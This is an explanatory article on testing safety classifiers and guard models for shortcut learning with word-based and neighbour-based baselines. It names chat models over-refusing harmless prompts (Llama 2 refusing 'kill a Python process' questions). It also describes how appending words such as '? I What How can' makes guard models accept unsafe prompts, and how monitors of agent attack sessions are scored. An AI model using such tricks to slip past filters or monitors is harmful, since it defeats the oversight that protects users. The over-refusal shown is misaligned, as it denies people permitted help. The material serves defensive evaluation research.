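# Simple baselines as a test for shortcut learning in safety classifiers

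## Safety classifiers, shortcuts and the purpose of a simple baseline

A safety classifier is a model that labels text, images or records of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe, or gives them a score that can be converted into such a label. Companies use these classifiers to stop dangerous requests to chatbots and agents, and researchers use them to grade other models. A classifier can do well on a test without recognizing harm. When most of the unsafe items in a dataset share certain words, a model that reacts to those words will agree with most of the labels.

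A simple baseline helps to detect shortcut learning. It is a predictor deliberately limited to little more than surface cues, such as a word, sentence form, length or file property, which a program can read without understanding what anyone is asking for or doing. If the baseline also scores well, the classifier's score is weaker evidence than it seemed, though it is harder to say how much weaker.

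### Where the labels come from

A guard model is a separate model trained to screen a language model's prompts or responses. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes several that read a text and return a word such as "safe" or "unsafe" according to a fixed list of risks. Training one can take a lot of labelled text; Alibaba used 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses for Qwen3Guard. Some labels come from people and others from language models. The guard model in *GLiGuard* (2026) learns from human annotations whether a prompt or response is safe, but its labels for the type of harm come from GPT-4.1, which was given the human label before assigning a category. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a pipeline in which another language model, GLM-5.1, relabels existing safety data. When the votes on an item split two to one, the developers label it "Borderline".

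An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They run each training prompt through the language model, take the activations at one middle layer, and fit the probe so that its output matches a safe or unsafe label. The simplest version averages a weighted sum over the $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt $S$:

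$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

Here $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$ and $w$ the learned weights. The probe flags the prompt when the score passes a threshold. This takes very little extra compute, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway. The labels depend on the source of the data. Prompts from attack datasets count as unsafe, while ordinary user traffic and prompts written for unrelated purposes count as safe. Any feature that differs between the sources, such as length or formatting, may then predict the label too. Kramár and colleagues also train on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are difficult to distinguish from attacks, which should make such features less useful for predicting the label.

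The remaining kind is the prompted judge, a general language model given written instructions to decide whether something is unsafe. It needs no labelled examples for training, but its developers still need them to measure how well it works and to choose between instructions. Kramár and colleagues, for example, tried eight alternatives to their original prompt and saw no significant improvement. A judge can also rely on surface cues, through associations it learned during its general training.

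In all three cases the test compares the classifier's output with the label recorded in the dataset. Careful annotators might label some of those items differently.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's output matches the recorded label. AUROC, often shortened to AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores above a randomly chosen safe one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

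Suppose a classifier gives three unsafe items the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three safe items 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses the unsafe item at 0.4 and wrongly flags the safe item at 0.7, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. To compute the AUROC, we pair every unsafe item with every safe one. The unsafe item has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

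Accuracy depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe items. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) audits a set of 731 recorded agent steps, 525 of them labeled unsafe. A rule that calls every step unsafe is right 72% of the time on this set. Its F1, a common measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught, is 0.836, which would look respectable in a results table. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on unsafe and safe items, is 0.500.

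AUROC avoids this problem because a constant score doesn't rank any item above another. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a deployed classifier uses only one. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) therefore also report how many positive items a probe catches when it wrongly flags only 1% of the negative ones. None of these metrics shows how the classifier reaches its decisions.

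### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails when a surface cue no longer predicts the label. This usage follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a toy experiment. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to classify by position.

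At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set with the same arrangement cannot distinguish between these rules, however many pictures it contains. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the training data indicates that shape is the intended answer.

The same thing can happen with words. "How do I kill a Python process?" is a routine question about stopping a computer program, but a classifier whose training data contained "kill" mostly in threats might flag it because of that one word. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts, such as "kill a person" for "kill a Python process". They tested whether chat models refused to answer, so their results do not cover separate classifiers.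 Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Those models are now old, and *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) prints a nearly identical Python question with a helpful answer from its own model. The question therefore illustrates the mistake but is not evidence of how often current guard models make it.

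A cue can be a style of writing as well as a single word. Tyagi and Heimersheim had between one and ten real spam emails to train a probe on, so they asked a language model to write more. Doubling the number of examples this way improved the probes, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made them worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated text.

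### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a classifier "has a shortcut problem" can mean that a cue predicts the labels in the data, that the classifier uses this cue, or that using it causes errors that matter in deployment. Each of these can be true while the next is false.

In an invented test set of 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, the word "kill" occurs in 40 unsafe prompts and 4 safe ones, all 4 about computer processes. A rule that flags every prompt containing the word gets 40 unsafe and 96 safe prompts right, an accuracy of 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. So the word predicts the labels, whether or not anyone has trained a classifier on them.

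Suppose one guard model labels all 44 of the "kill" prompts correctly, and its verdicts stay the same when "kill" is replaced with "stop" in the programming questions and with "murder" in the threats. The cue predicts the labels, but there is no sign that this model uses it. Another guard model flags all 44 prompts, but clears the 4 programming questions when "kill" is replaced with "stop", so this model does use the word. That would rarely matter in a service that answers questions about bus timetables, where harmless uses of "kill" almost never come up, but in a coding assistant, where developers often ask about killing processes, the model would block many legitimate questions.

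Demirkiran and Ernstberger audited 576 recorded sessions from LinuxArena, a test environment in which AI agents work on live software and some sessions contain an attack. The average length of the agent's commands separated attacks from honest sessions with an AUROC of 0.910, with shorter commands being more suspicious. A Claude Opus 4.6 monitor had also scored a smaller group of sessions. Among sessions in that group with commands of roughly similar length, the monitor's AUROC was 0.896, against 0.607 for command length, so the monitor must have used more than command length.

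A classifier's decisions can also be associated with a feature that it does not use. In another dataset, some of the recorded steps contain a tag that marks text from an outside source. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a prompted judge, blocked safe steps with the tag 10.48 percentage points more often than safe steps without it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger then renamed the tag in 64 steps and changed nothing else, and Luna's blocking rate changed by 0.00 points, with a range of about 3 points either way. The tagged steps evidently differed from the others in other ways too. The same edit lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's blocking rate by 8.33 points, all of it on safe steps, so Haiku does react to the tag. The study does not establish whether that reaction would cause harm in practice, because it executed no agent actions. Part of the change may even be reasonable, since the new tag marked the text more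 plainly as untrusted.

### The hypothesis-only baselines of 2018

The best-known use of a deliberately limited baseline comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true, false or neither. To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

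In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it could not do the task as intended. It still labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. The habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses explain much of this. They tended to use "nobody" and "no" to write contradictions, and general words like "animal" and "outdoors" to write statements that followed from the premise.

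Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into an Easy part, which the limited classifier got right, and a Hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That is plausible, but the score would also drop if Hard pairs were more difficult for other reasons or had more wrong labels. The limited classifier's 67% accuracy is solid evidence that the data contain the cues, but showing that the full models rely on them requires more evidence.

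Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, also tested a hypothesis-only model, using ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On one, it even beat the best published result for models given both sentences, 86.6% to 80.6%. On several others it did no better than guessing the most common label, which is reassuring because a test that flagged every dataset would be useless. Poliak and colleagues asked that future dataset reports include such a baseline.

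The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) also cautions that a baseline above chance points to cues in the data without identifying them, and that a baseline at chance does not guarantee that the data are free of cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers succeed on pairs written by language models, not only on those written by crowd workers. This is relevant to safety data because language models now write or label some of it.

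### The test in outline

A safety prompt has no premise to withhold, so the baseline must be limited in another way. A lexical baseline uses only which words or short word sequences occur in the prompt. A neighbour baseline outputs the average label of the training items most similar to the input. Where possible, both use the same training data as the classifier under test.

The tester first scores the baseline against the recorded labels on items kept out of training, and compares that score with the score of a rule that always gives the more common label. This measures how well the cues predict the labels. The tester then runs the classifier on the same items and compares its outputs with the recorded labels and with the baseline's outputs, looking most closely at the conflict set, the items on which the baseline and the recorded label disagree.

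The second comparison can reveal differences between classifiers with the same accuracy. In the invented set of 200 prompts, the "kill" rule is wrong on 64, made up of the 4 programming questions and the 60 unsafe prompts that do not contain the word. Suppose two classifiers each make 20 errors, for an accuracy of 90%, but the first makes 6 of them on those 64 prompts and the second makes 18. If errors fell at random, 6 or 7 of the 20 would be on those prompts. The second classifier's result is a reason to suspect that it relies on the word or on something that tends to appear with it, although those 64 prompts might just be difficult. To find out whether the errors matter, the tester needs figures from outside the test set, such as how often users ask about killing processes and how much trouble a wrong block causes them.

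## Baselines built from words

A rule that flags every prompt containing "kill" is about the smallest possible lexical baseline. Stronger ones use more words and learn from the training labels how much weight to give each word. Four versions, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a fixed word list, a list of words chosen for their association with a label, naive Bayes, and logistic regression.

### From a word list to logistic regression

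A fixed word list needs no training. A program simply searches for listed words that tend to occur in harmful text. Sarker, Sultana and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ToxiSpanSE* on comments software developers write when they review each other's code. They used 167 words from two earlier studies to mark the toxic words in each sentence. On sentences that contained toxic words, the list reached an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on labelled comments. On sentences without any, the list scored slightly higher, 0.95 to 0.92.

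A word list cannot distinguish a programmer's "kill" from a threat, and RoBERTa sometimes made the same kind of mistake. It marked "WTF" as toxic when it was the name of a software library, and "stupid" when a reviewer was talking about themselves. As a test for shortcuts, a fixed list also misses cues peculiar to one dataset, such as a question mark, which nobody would think to put on a list of suspicious words.

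Local mutual information (LMI) can find such cues, because it ranks every word in the training data by its association with a label:

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of training prompts that contain the word $w$ and have the label $y$, $p(y)$ is the share of all training prompts that have that label, and $p(y\mid w)$ is the share of prompts containing $w$ that have it. The logarithm is positive if the label is more common among prompts with the word than among all prompts. Multiplying by $p(w,y)$ gives more weight to words that occur often.

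Suppose the training data are the 200 invented prompts from before, with "kill" in 40 unsafe prompts and 4 safe ones. For the unsafe label, $p(w,y)$ is 40/200, or 0.20, and $p(y\mid w)$ is 40/44, or 0.909. The LMI is 0.20 × log(0.909/0.5), which is 0.120 with natural logarithms. The table adds three invented entries.

| Word | Unsafe prompts | Safe prompts | Associated label | Logarithm alone | LMI | z |
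|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "?" | 20 | 70 | safe | 0.44 | 0.155 | 5.3 |
| "kill" | 40 | 4 | unsafe | 0.60 | 0.120 | 5.4 |
| "the" | 84 | 76 | unsafe | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.6 |
| a rare slur | 3 | 0 | unsafe | 0.69 | 0.010 | 1.7 |

The logarithm alone, known as pointwise mutual information, puts the slur first although it occurs in only three prompts. LMI puts it last, behind even "the", which is almost equally common in both groups. The last column is a statistical test from Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*:

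$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of the $n$ prompts containing the word that have the associated label, and $p_0$ is the share we would expect if the word carried no information, in this case 0.5. A large $z$ means the difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. "Kill" and the question mark clearly stand out by this measure and "the" does not, so a very common word may rank near the top by LMI only because it is common. Gardner and colleagues applied the test to the 28,000 words in SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs in which Gururangan and colleagues had found annotation artifacts. The test identified many more words than pointwise mutual information would have suggested.

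LMI only ranks words. To turn the ranking into a baseline, a tester can take, for example, the top 100 words for each label and flag a prompt if it contains more words from the unsafe list than from the safe list. This rule gives every listed word equal weight.

Naive Bayes gives each word its own weight. It starts from the overall odds that a prompt is unsafe and adjusts them for every word in the prompt $x$:

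$$\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe}\mid x)}{p(\text{safe}\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}+\sum_{w\in x}\log\frac{p(w\mid\text{unsafe})}{p(w\mid\text{safe})}$$

In the table, "kill" is 10 times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones, and the question mark is 3.5 times as common in safe ones. For "How do I kill a Python process?", these two features give odds of 10 to 3.5, or about 2.9 to 1, that the prompt is unsafe. The other words may change these odds. Features can also be n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, so the pair "Python process" could get its own weight and lower the odds. The slur never occurs in a safe prompt, so it would get an infinite weight. Programs usually prevent this by adding a small number to every count.

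The formula holds only if words occur independently of each other once we know the label, and they don't. "Credit" and "card", for example, often occur together, and naive Bayes then counts nearly the same evidence twice.

Logistic regression also adds up one weight per feature, but it fits all the weights together, so words that always occur together share the weight. It often uses TF-IDF features, which multiply a word's frequency in a text by a factor that is larger for words found in fewer texts, so common words like "the" count for little. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) trained logistic regression and a variant of naive Bayes to sort Polish text into five categories of harmful content. Logistic regression reached a macro-F1 (the average of the five categories' F1 scores) of 0.868 on validation data, and the naive Bayes variant reached 0.717.

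None of these baselines represents who does what to whom. With single words as features, "my husband threatened my sister" and "my sister threatened my husband" are identical. Word pairs separate the two, but this helps only if "husband threatened" occurred often enough in training for the model to learn a weight for it. A word-pair model can also learn that "not dangerous" differs from "dangerous", but it misses the negation in "not, as far as anyone knows, dangerous" because the two words aren't adjacent. Each weight also stays the same whatever else the prompt contains. If "process" counts towards safe because programmers kill processes, it also counts towards safe in a question about the process for making nerve gas.

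### Question words in WildGuard's training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) used LMI to study two guard models, WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard. They began with WildGuard's public training dataset, much of which was written by language models. The five tokens most strongly associated with the safe label were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Safe prompts in this dataset are typically questions, such as "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?", while unsafe prompts tend to be commands that begin with "Write", "Create" or "Generate".

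This shows that a cue predicts the labels in the training data. To test whether the guard models use such cues, Tasawong and colleagues ran two experiments with the 100 top-ranked words for each label from each model's own training data.

In the first, they drew 1 to 100 of the unsafe-associated words at random and joined them into meaningless prompts. They counted every prompt as safe, so any flag was an error. Both models generally flagged more of these prompts as the number of words grew, which did not happen in the same way with random words from the vocabulary. The models therefore react to the words even without a sentence around them. It is less clear how much this matters, because real users rarely send lists of disconnected words and it isn't obvious that a guard model should let such a list through.

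The second experiment is closer to a realistic attack. Tasawong and colleagues took 683 unsafe prompts from ORBench, a benchmark for excessive refusals, and appended safe-associated words, so that a request to shame a teenager might end in "? I What How can". The more words they added, the more unsafe prompts the models accepted, up to 135 (20%) for NemoGuard and 20 (3%) for WildGuard. Some of these would have passed without the added words. In a separate test on ORBench, NemoGuard missed 5.8% of unsafe prompts and WildGuard 0.8%, which would be about 40 and 5 of the 683 if the prompts were comparable.

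The difference between the two models is surprising given their training data. In WildGuard's data, safe-associated words make up 33.0% of the words in an average safe prompt and 9.6% in an average unsafe one. In NemoGuard's data the shares are 28.8% and 24.8%, so the words are a much weaker cue, yet the added words fooled NemoGuard more often. Two models are too few for a general rule, but they show that a tester can't infer how much a model relies on a cue from how well the cue predicts the model's training labels.

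Tasawong and colleagues then examined whether the cues explain errors on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they computed how many of the words in safe prompts were on WildGuard's two lists and compared this with WildGuard's precision (the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe prompts it flags).

| Dataset | Safe-associated words in safe prompts | Unsafe-associated words in safe prompts | WildGuard's precision | WildGuard's recall |
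|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | – | – |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

On every benchmark except XSTest, safe prompts contain more unsafe-associated words than safe-associated ones, the reverse of the training data. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that this shift makes WildGuard reject safe prompts. WildGuard's precision is highest on the two benchmarks where safe-associated words are most common, but among the other four it rises as these words become rarer. Precision also depends on how many unsafe prompts a benchmark contains, and some benchmarks are harder than others. On ORBench, five of the six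 guard models that Tasawong and colleagues tested had a precision below 53%, although their developers had trained them on different data.

Two other results in the paper count against a purely lexical explanation. On XSTest, the words on WildGuard's lists are almost equally common in safe and unsafe prompts, and safe-associated words are slightly more common in the unsafe ones, at 36.2%. A model that only counted these words would do badly there, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of the unsafe prompts with hardly any false alarms. NemoGuard has different word lists. Of the benchmarks, XSTest has the safe prompts least like NemoGuard's safe training prompts, yet NemoGuard's precision there was its second highest, at 83.0%. Neither model works like a keyword detector, although adding words can change the verdicts of both.

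Finally, Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the cues without retraining WildGuard. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning and keeps the vocabulary, ran the model on the shuffled version, and subtracted part of that score from the original one:

$$f_{\text{corrected}}(X)=f(X)-\alpha\,\lambda\,f(\text{shuffled }X)$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\lambda$ depends on how many of the prompt's words are associated with the label in question. Suppose a model flags every prompt with a score above 0, and a safe prompt scores 0.5 in its normal order and 1.5 when shuffled. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the corrected score is $0.5 - 1 \times 0.4 \times 1.5 = -0.1$, so the model doesn't flag the prompt.

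Averaged over the six benchmarks, a full-strength correction for unsafe-associated words raised WildGuard's precision from 69.2% to 75.0% and lowered its recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. F1 peaked at 80.8% with a somewhat weaker correction, up from 79.6% without correction. Correcting for safe-associated words instead raised recall to 95.0% and lowered precision to 65.1%.

The trade-off arises partly because shuffling keeps useful information as well as misleading cues. The words "build", "pipe" and "bomb" are concerning in any order, so subtracting the shuffled score removes some legitimate evidence. Raising the threshold for a flag would also typically increase precision and reduce recall, and a 1.2-point gain in F1 is weak evidence that the correction does much more than that. Tasawong and colleagues consider the correction insufficient and recommend more varied training data and better training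 methods.

### How well lexical baselines generalise

A lexical baseline can do well on data like its training data and fail on other data. If the classifier stays accurate where the baseline fails, it must be using something other than the words the baseline relies on. If both fail, the classifier may have relied on the same words, or the new data may just be harder.

The Polish classifier Baszta and its lexical baseline both did much worse on adversarial prompts than on validation data. Baszta, a fine-tuned language model with 124 million parameters, had a macro-F1 of 0.911 on validation data, and the baseline, a logistic regression, had 0.868. On Gadzi Język, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, their scores fell by about the same amount, to 0.496 and 0.462. The prompts in this set are mostly commands, such as requests to devise a strategy or write instructions, whereas most of the training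 texts are statements.

The narrow gap should be interpreted cautiously for several reasons. The baseline used sequences of three to five characters as well as words, so it could recognize parts of words and some misspellings. Górski and colleagues set the two models' decision thresholds on different data. After they recalibrated Baszta on part of Gadzi Język, it scored 0.699 on the rest, so much of its drop came from badly placed thresholds. The test set is also lopsided, since all 520 prompts are unsafe and 97% of them concern crime. A program that always answered "crime" would reach 0.910 on micro-F1, which pools all the decisions before computing the score. Baszta scored 0.778 on this measure with the same thresholds that gave the 0.496.

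In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the researchers trained a baseline, a linear support vector machine, on TF-IDF features from synthetic conversations. On their evaluation datasets, the baseline did significantly worse than an activation probe that learns which tokens to weight most.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) built test sets meant to weaken their lexical baseline, a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of up to 10,000 words and word pairs. They compared this baseline with activation probes trained on one language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and transferred to the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B without using labels for the second model.

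The keyword-holdout test excludes every test item that contains any of the 50 words most predictive for the baseline. The lexically matched test uses equal numbers of positive and negative items with similar vocabularies. The table gives the AUROC on each version.

| Task | Predictor | Standard test | Keyword holdout | Lexically matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
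| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | undefined | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | undefined | 0.778 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |

The baseline naturally gets worse when the items containing its best words are removed, so the probe's result is more informative. On toxicity, the probe ranked the remaining items as well as before, so it doesn't depend on those 50 words. The moderation result suggests the same, but its 95% interval is wide, from 0.72 to 1.0.

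The holdout test could not be run for jailbreaking, where the task is to spot prompts that try to get a model to break its safety rules. Every positive item in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so excluding those items left no positives. High accuracy on this dataset is therefore poor evidence that a classifier recognizes jailbreaks with unfamiliar wording. In the lexically matched test, the baseline beat the probe on jailbreaking. Some lexical differences must remain in that test, because a baseline that uses only words and word pairs still scored between 0.71 and 0.83. This contradicts Lee and Kondor's claim that the test eliminates lexical shortcuts entirely.

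Lee and Kondor also ran the tests on movie-review sentiment, where the baseline reached 0.845 on the standard test and the probe reached 0.966. They attribute the gap to sarcasm and to phrases like "not bad", which a model that adds up word weights handles poorly.

A baseline can also score low because it had too little training data. On toxicity, Lee and Kondor's baseline reached an AUROC of 0.668 with 25 labelled examples, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with all of the roughly 5,000. Only about 38 of the 500 examples were toxic. A tester who trains the baseline on a small sample may wrongly conclude that the task requires more than vocabulary.

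### When a predictive word is a shortcut

A baseline's success would not be a concern if the words it uses were good reasons for the label. Researchers disagree about whether any single word can be a good reason.

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. If two labels are equally common, the texts containing any given word should be split evenly between them. Their example is "amazing" in a movie review. The word usually occurs in positive reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be sarcastic or negated and would not judge the review by that word alone. A model that does so has learned how often people use the word in praise, rather than how to understand the review.

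Gardner and colleagues also show how such associations arise even if the language is balanced. Suppose a writer discards a fraction $r$ of the safe examples containing "kill" because the word makes them think of violence. The unsafe share of the remaining examples with that word is then $1/(2-r)$, or two thirds if the writer discards half. Collecting more examples the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes the association easier to detect. Even mild associations affected the models the researchers examined. When they gave a model trained on SNLI single words as input, its predicted probability for a label was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with a high $z$ for that label than for words with a low $z$.

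Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that this standard puts very different words in the same category. Suppose "amazing" and "pizza" both correlate with positive restaurant reviews, the second only because these reviewers like pizza. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. The label is invariant only to the first change, so "pizza" is a spurious cue in the causal sense and "amazing" is not. "Pizza" is also the less reliable cue, since other reviewers may dislike pizza, while "amazing" is unlikely to become negative.

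Eisenstein also shows that real text would rarely meet the stricter standard. Suppose 90% of positive reviews call something "great" and the other 10% call it "not bad", while 90% of negative reviews say "bad" and 10% say "not great". "Great" then appears in nine times as many positive reviews as negative ones, even if annotators introduced no bias. The word would be unrelated to the label only if reviewers negated their adjectives half the time. Eisenstein argues that because almost every word correlates with the label to some degree, identifying the spurious correlations requires knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

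The two positions are closer than they look, because Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" is sensible if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. They object to treating the resulting accuracy as a sign of understanding. A company running a guard model mainly wants accurate verdicts, so it has no reason to forbid every informative word. But some users will choose their words to get past the filter, so the company also needs a model that doesn't depend on any single word.

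Replacing a word, as Eisenstein does, settles the question only if people agree on the correct label afterwards. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) splits the question into two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word in a text that has the label changes the correct label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text without the label makes that label correct. A director's name in a movie review scores low on both, and a model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, so a model has to use it together with the words around it.

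A safety classifier that relies on question marks is using a shortcut, because adding a question mark to a dangerous request doesn't make it safe. "How do I build a pipe bomb?" and "Tell me how to build a pipe bomb." deserve the same label. Questions may more often ask for an explanation than for a finished threat or scam, which can be a real difference in harm, but the punctuation doesn't cause that difference.

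Like "not", the word "kill" can be necessary for a request to be harmful without being sufficient. Replacing "kill" with "greet" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" makes the request harmless, but adding "kill" to a question about stopping a Python process doesn't make it harmful. A classifier should therefore react to "kill", and the reaction is a shortcut only when the word decides the verdict regardless of its object. Joshi and colleagues point out that checking whether the verdict stays the same after a replacement is the wrong test for such words, because the verdict often should change.

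For slurs, the answer depends on what the label means. Baszta's categories include "vulgar", which covers crude language whether or not it targets anyone, and "hate", which requires hostility towards a person or group. For a category like "vulgar", the presence of a slur practically settles the label, so a word list is a reasonable classifier. It doesn't settle the label for "hate", because a victim may quote a slur when reporting abuse, and a person can express hatred without using one. The same baseline score could therefore be harmless for "vulgar" but a warning sign for "hate".

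A tester can go through the top-ranked words and train a second baseline only on those that have no bearing on harm, such as question marks and "the". If that baseline still predicts the labels well, the dataset contains cues that no safety policy would justify.

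## Baselines built from the labels of similar training items

A neighbour baseline scores a prompt by averaging the labels of similar training items, instead of learning a weight for each word. A prompt that mostly resembles unsafe prompts therefore gets a high score. Depending on how the tester measures similarity, the baseline can pick up templates and topics that word weights would miss.

### Averaging the neighbours' labels

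The tester chooses a measure of similarity $s$ and a number of neighbours $k$. With 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the baseline's score for a new item $x$ is

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} s(x,x_i)\,y_i}{\sum_{i\in N_k(x)} s(x,x_i)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ training items most similar to $x$, and $y_i$ is the recorded label of training item $x_i$, with 1 meaning unsafe. Suppose the five nearest items have labels 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 and similarities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3.5, or 0.69. The unweighted mean is 3/5, or 0.60. Weighting raises the score because the three unsafe neighbours are also the closest.

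Some versions favour close neighbours much more strongly. kNNGuard, a safety classifier that works by neighbour search, weights each neighbour by one divided by its distance (Ronchetti, 2026, *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*). Distance is 1 minus similarity, so the same five neighbours have distances from 0.1 to 0.5 and the score rises to 0.80. An exact copy of a training item would have a distance of zero and an infinite weight, unless the program sets a limit.

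The baseline's scores also depend on $k$, the number of neighbours it uses. With one neighbour, it copies that neighbour's label, even if the label is wrong. If $k$ covers the whole training set and all items count equally, every prompt gets the same score. Testers usually pick a value in between by trying several on validation data.

Labels can also be ratings, such as severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Five neighbours rated 4, 3, 3, 1 and 0, with the same similarities as before, have a weighted mean of 2.49. The baseline predicts this mean, and the natural comparison is with a rule that always predicts the average rating of the training data. The mean doesn't show how much the neighbours differ, since a mix of 0s and 4s can give the same prediction as a set of 2s. It also rarely reaches either end of the scale, so the baseline tends to underrate the most severe items. A tester who cares mainly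 about severe items can convert the ratings to "severe" and "not severe" before averaging.

### What the similarity measure picks up

With TF-IDF features, two prompts are similar if they share words, especially rare ones. The nearest neighbours of "How do I kill a Python process?" might include a question about killing a python in the garden. A strong result with this measure indicates that shared wording predicts the label.

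A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a whole text. The model is trained to give similar numbers to texts with related meanings, so the Python question would probably be near "How can I stop a frozen program?", even though the two share few words. A baseline that uses the labels of such neighbours mainly tests whether a shared topic predicts the label.

Ronchetti's results show that this baseline works better when the label depends on topic than when it depends on a finer judgement. The audit used 13 neighbours and a reference set of 50 positive and 50 negative examples for each task. On harmful content, neighbours found with a small sentence-embedding model gave an average AUROC of 0.81 for prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens. When the task was to decide whether a passage supports an answer, AUROC stayed between 0.46 and 0.56 at every length, and an embedding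 model that could process the full text did no better. Supported and unsupported answers to the same question share a topic, so their embeddings are nearly the same.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a fast guardrail built on sentence embeddings, claims that the embeddings capture the main intent of a prompt. It points out that effective classification requires harmful and benign prompts to have clearly separate average embeddings. But the averages would also be separate if the harmful prompts were about weapons and the benign ones about cooking.

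Testing whether embeddings also capture harm requires safe and unsafe items on the same topic. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) used pairs of chatbot responses to the same prompt, one labelled safe and one unsafe. Similarity to the average safe response did not separate them, with AUROCs of 0.457 to 0.501 across four embedding models. A score based on the difference between the average safe and average unsafe responses reached 0.668 to 0.738. The embeddings therefore contain some information about harm beyond the topic, although response length alone reached 0.595. The first result is a reason not to treat resemblance to safe items as evidence of safety, though neither score is a neighbour baseline.

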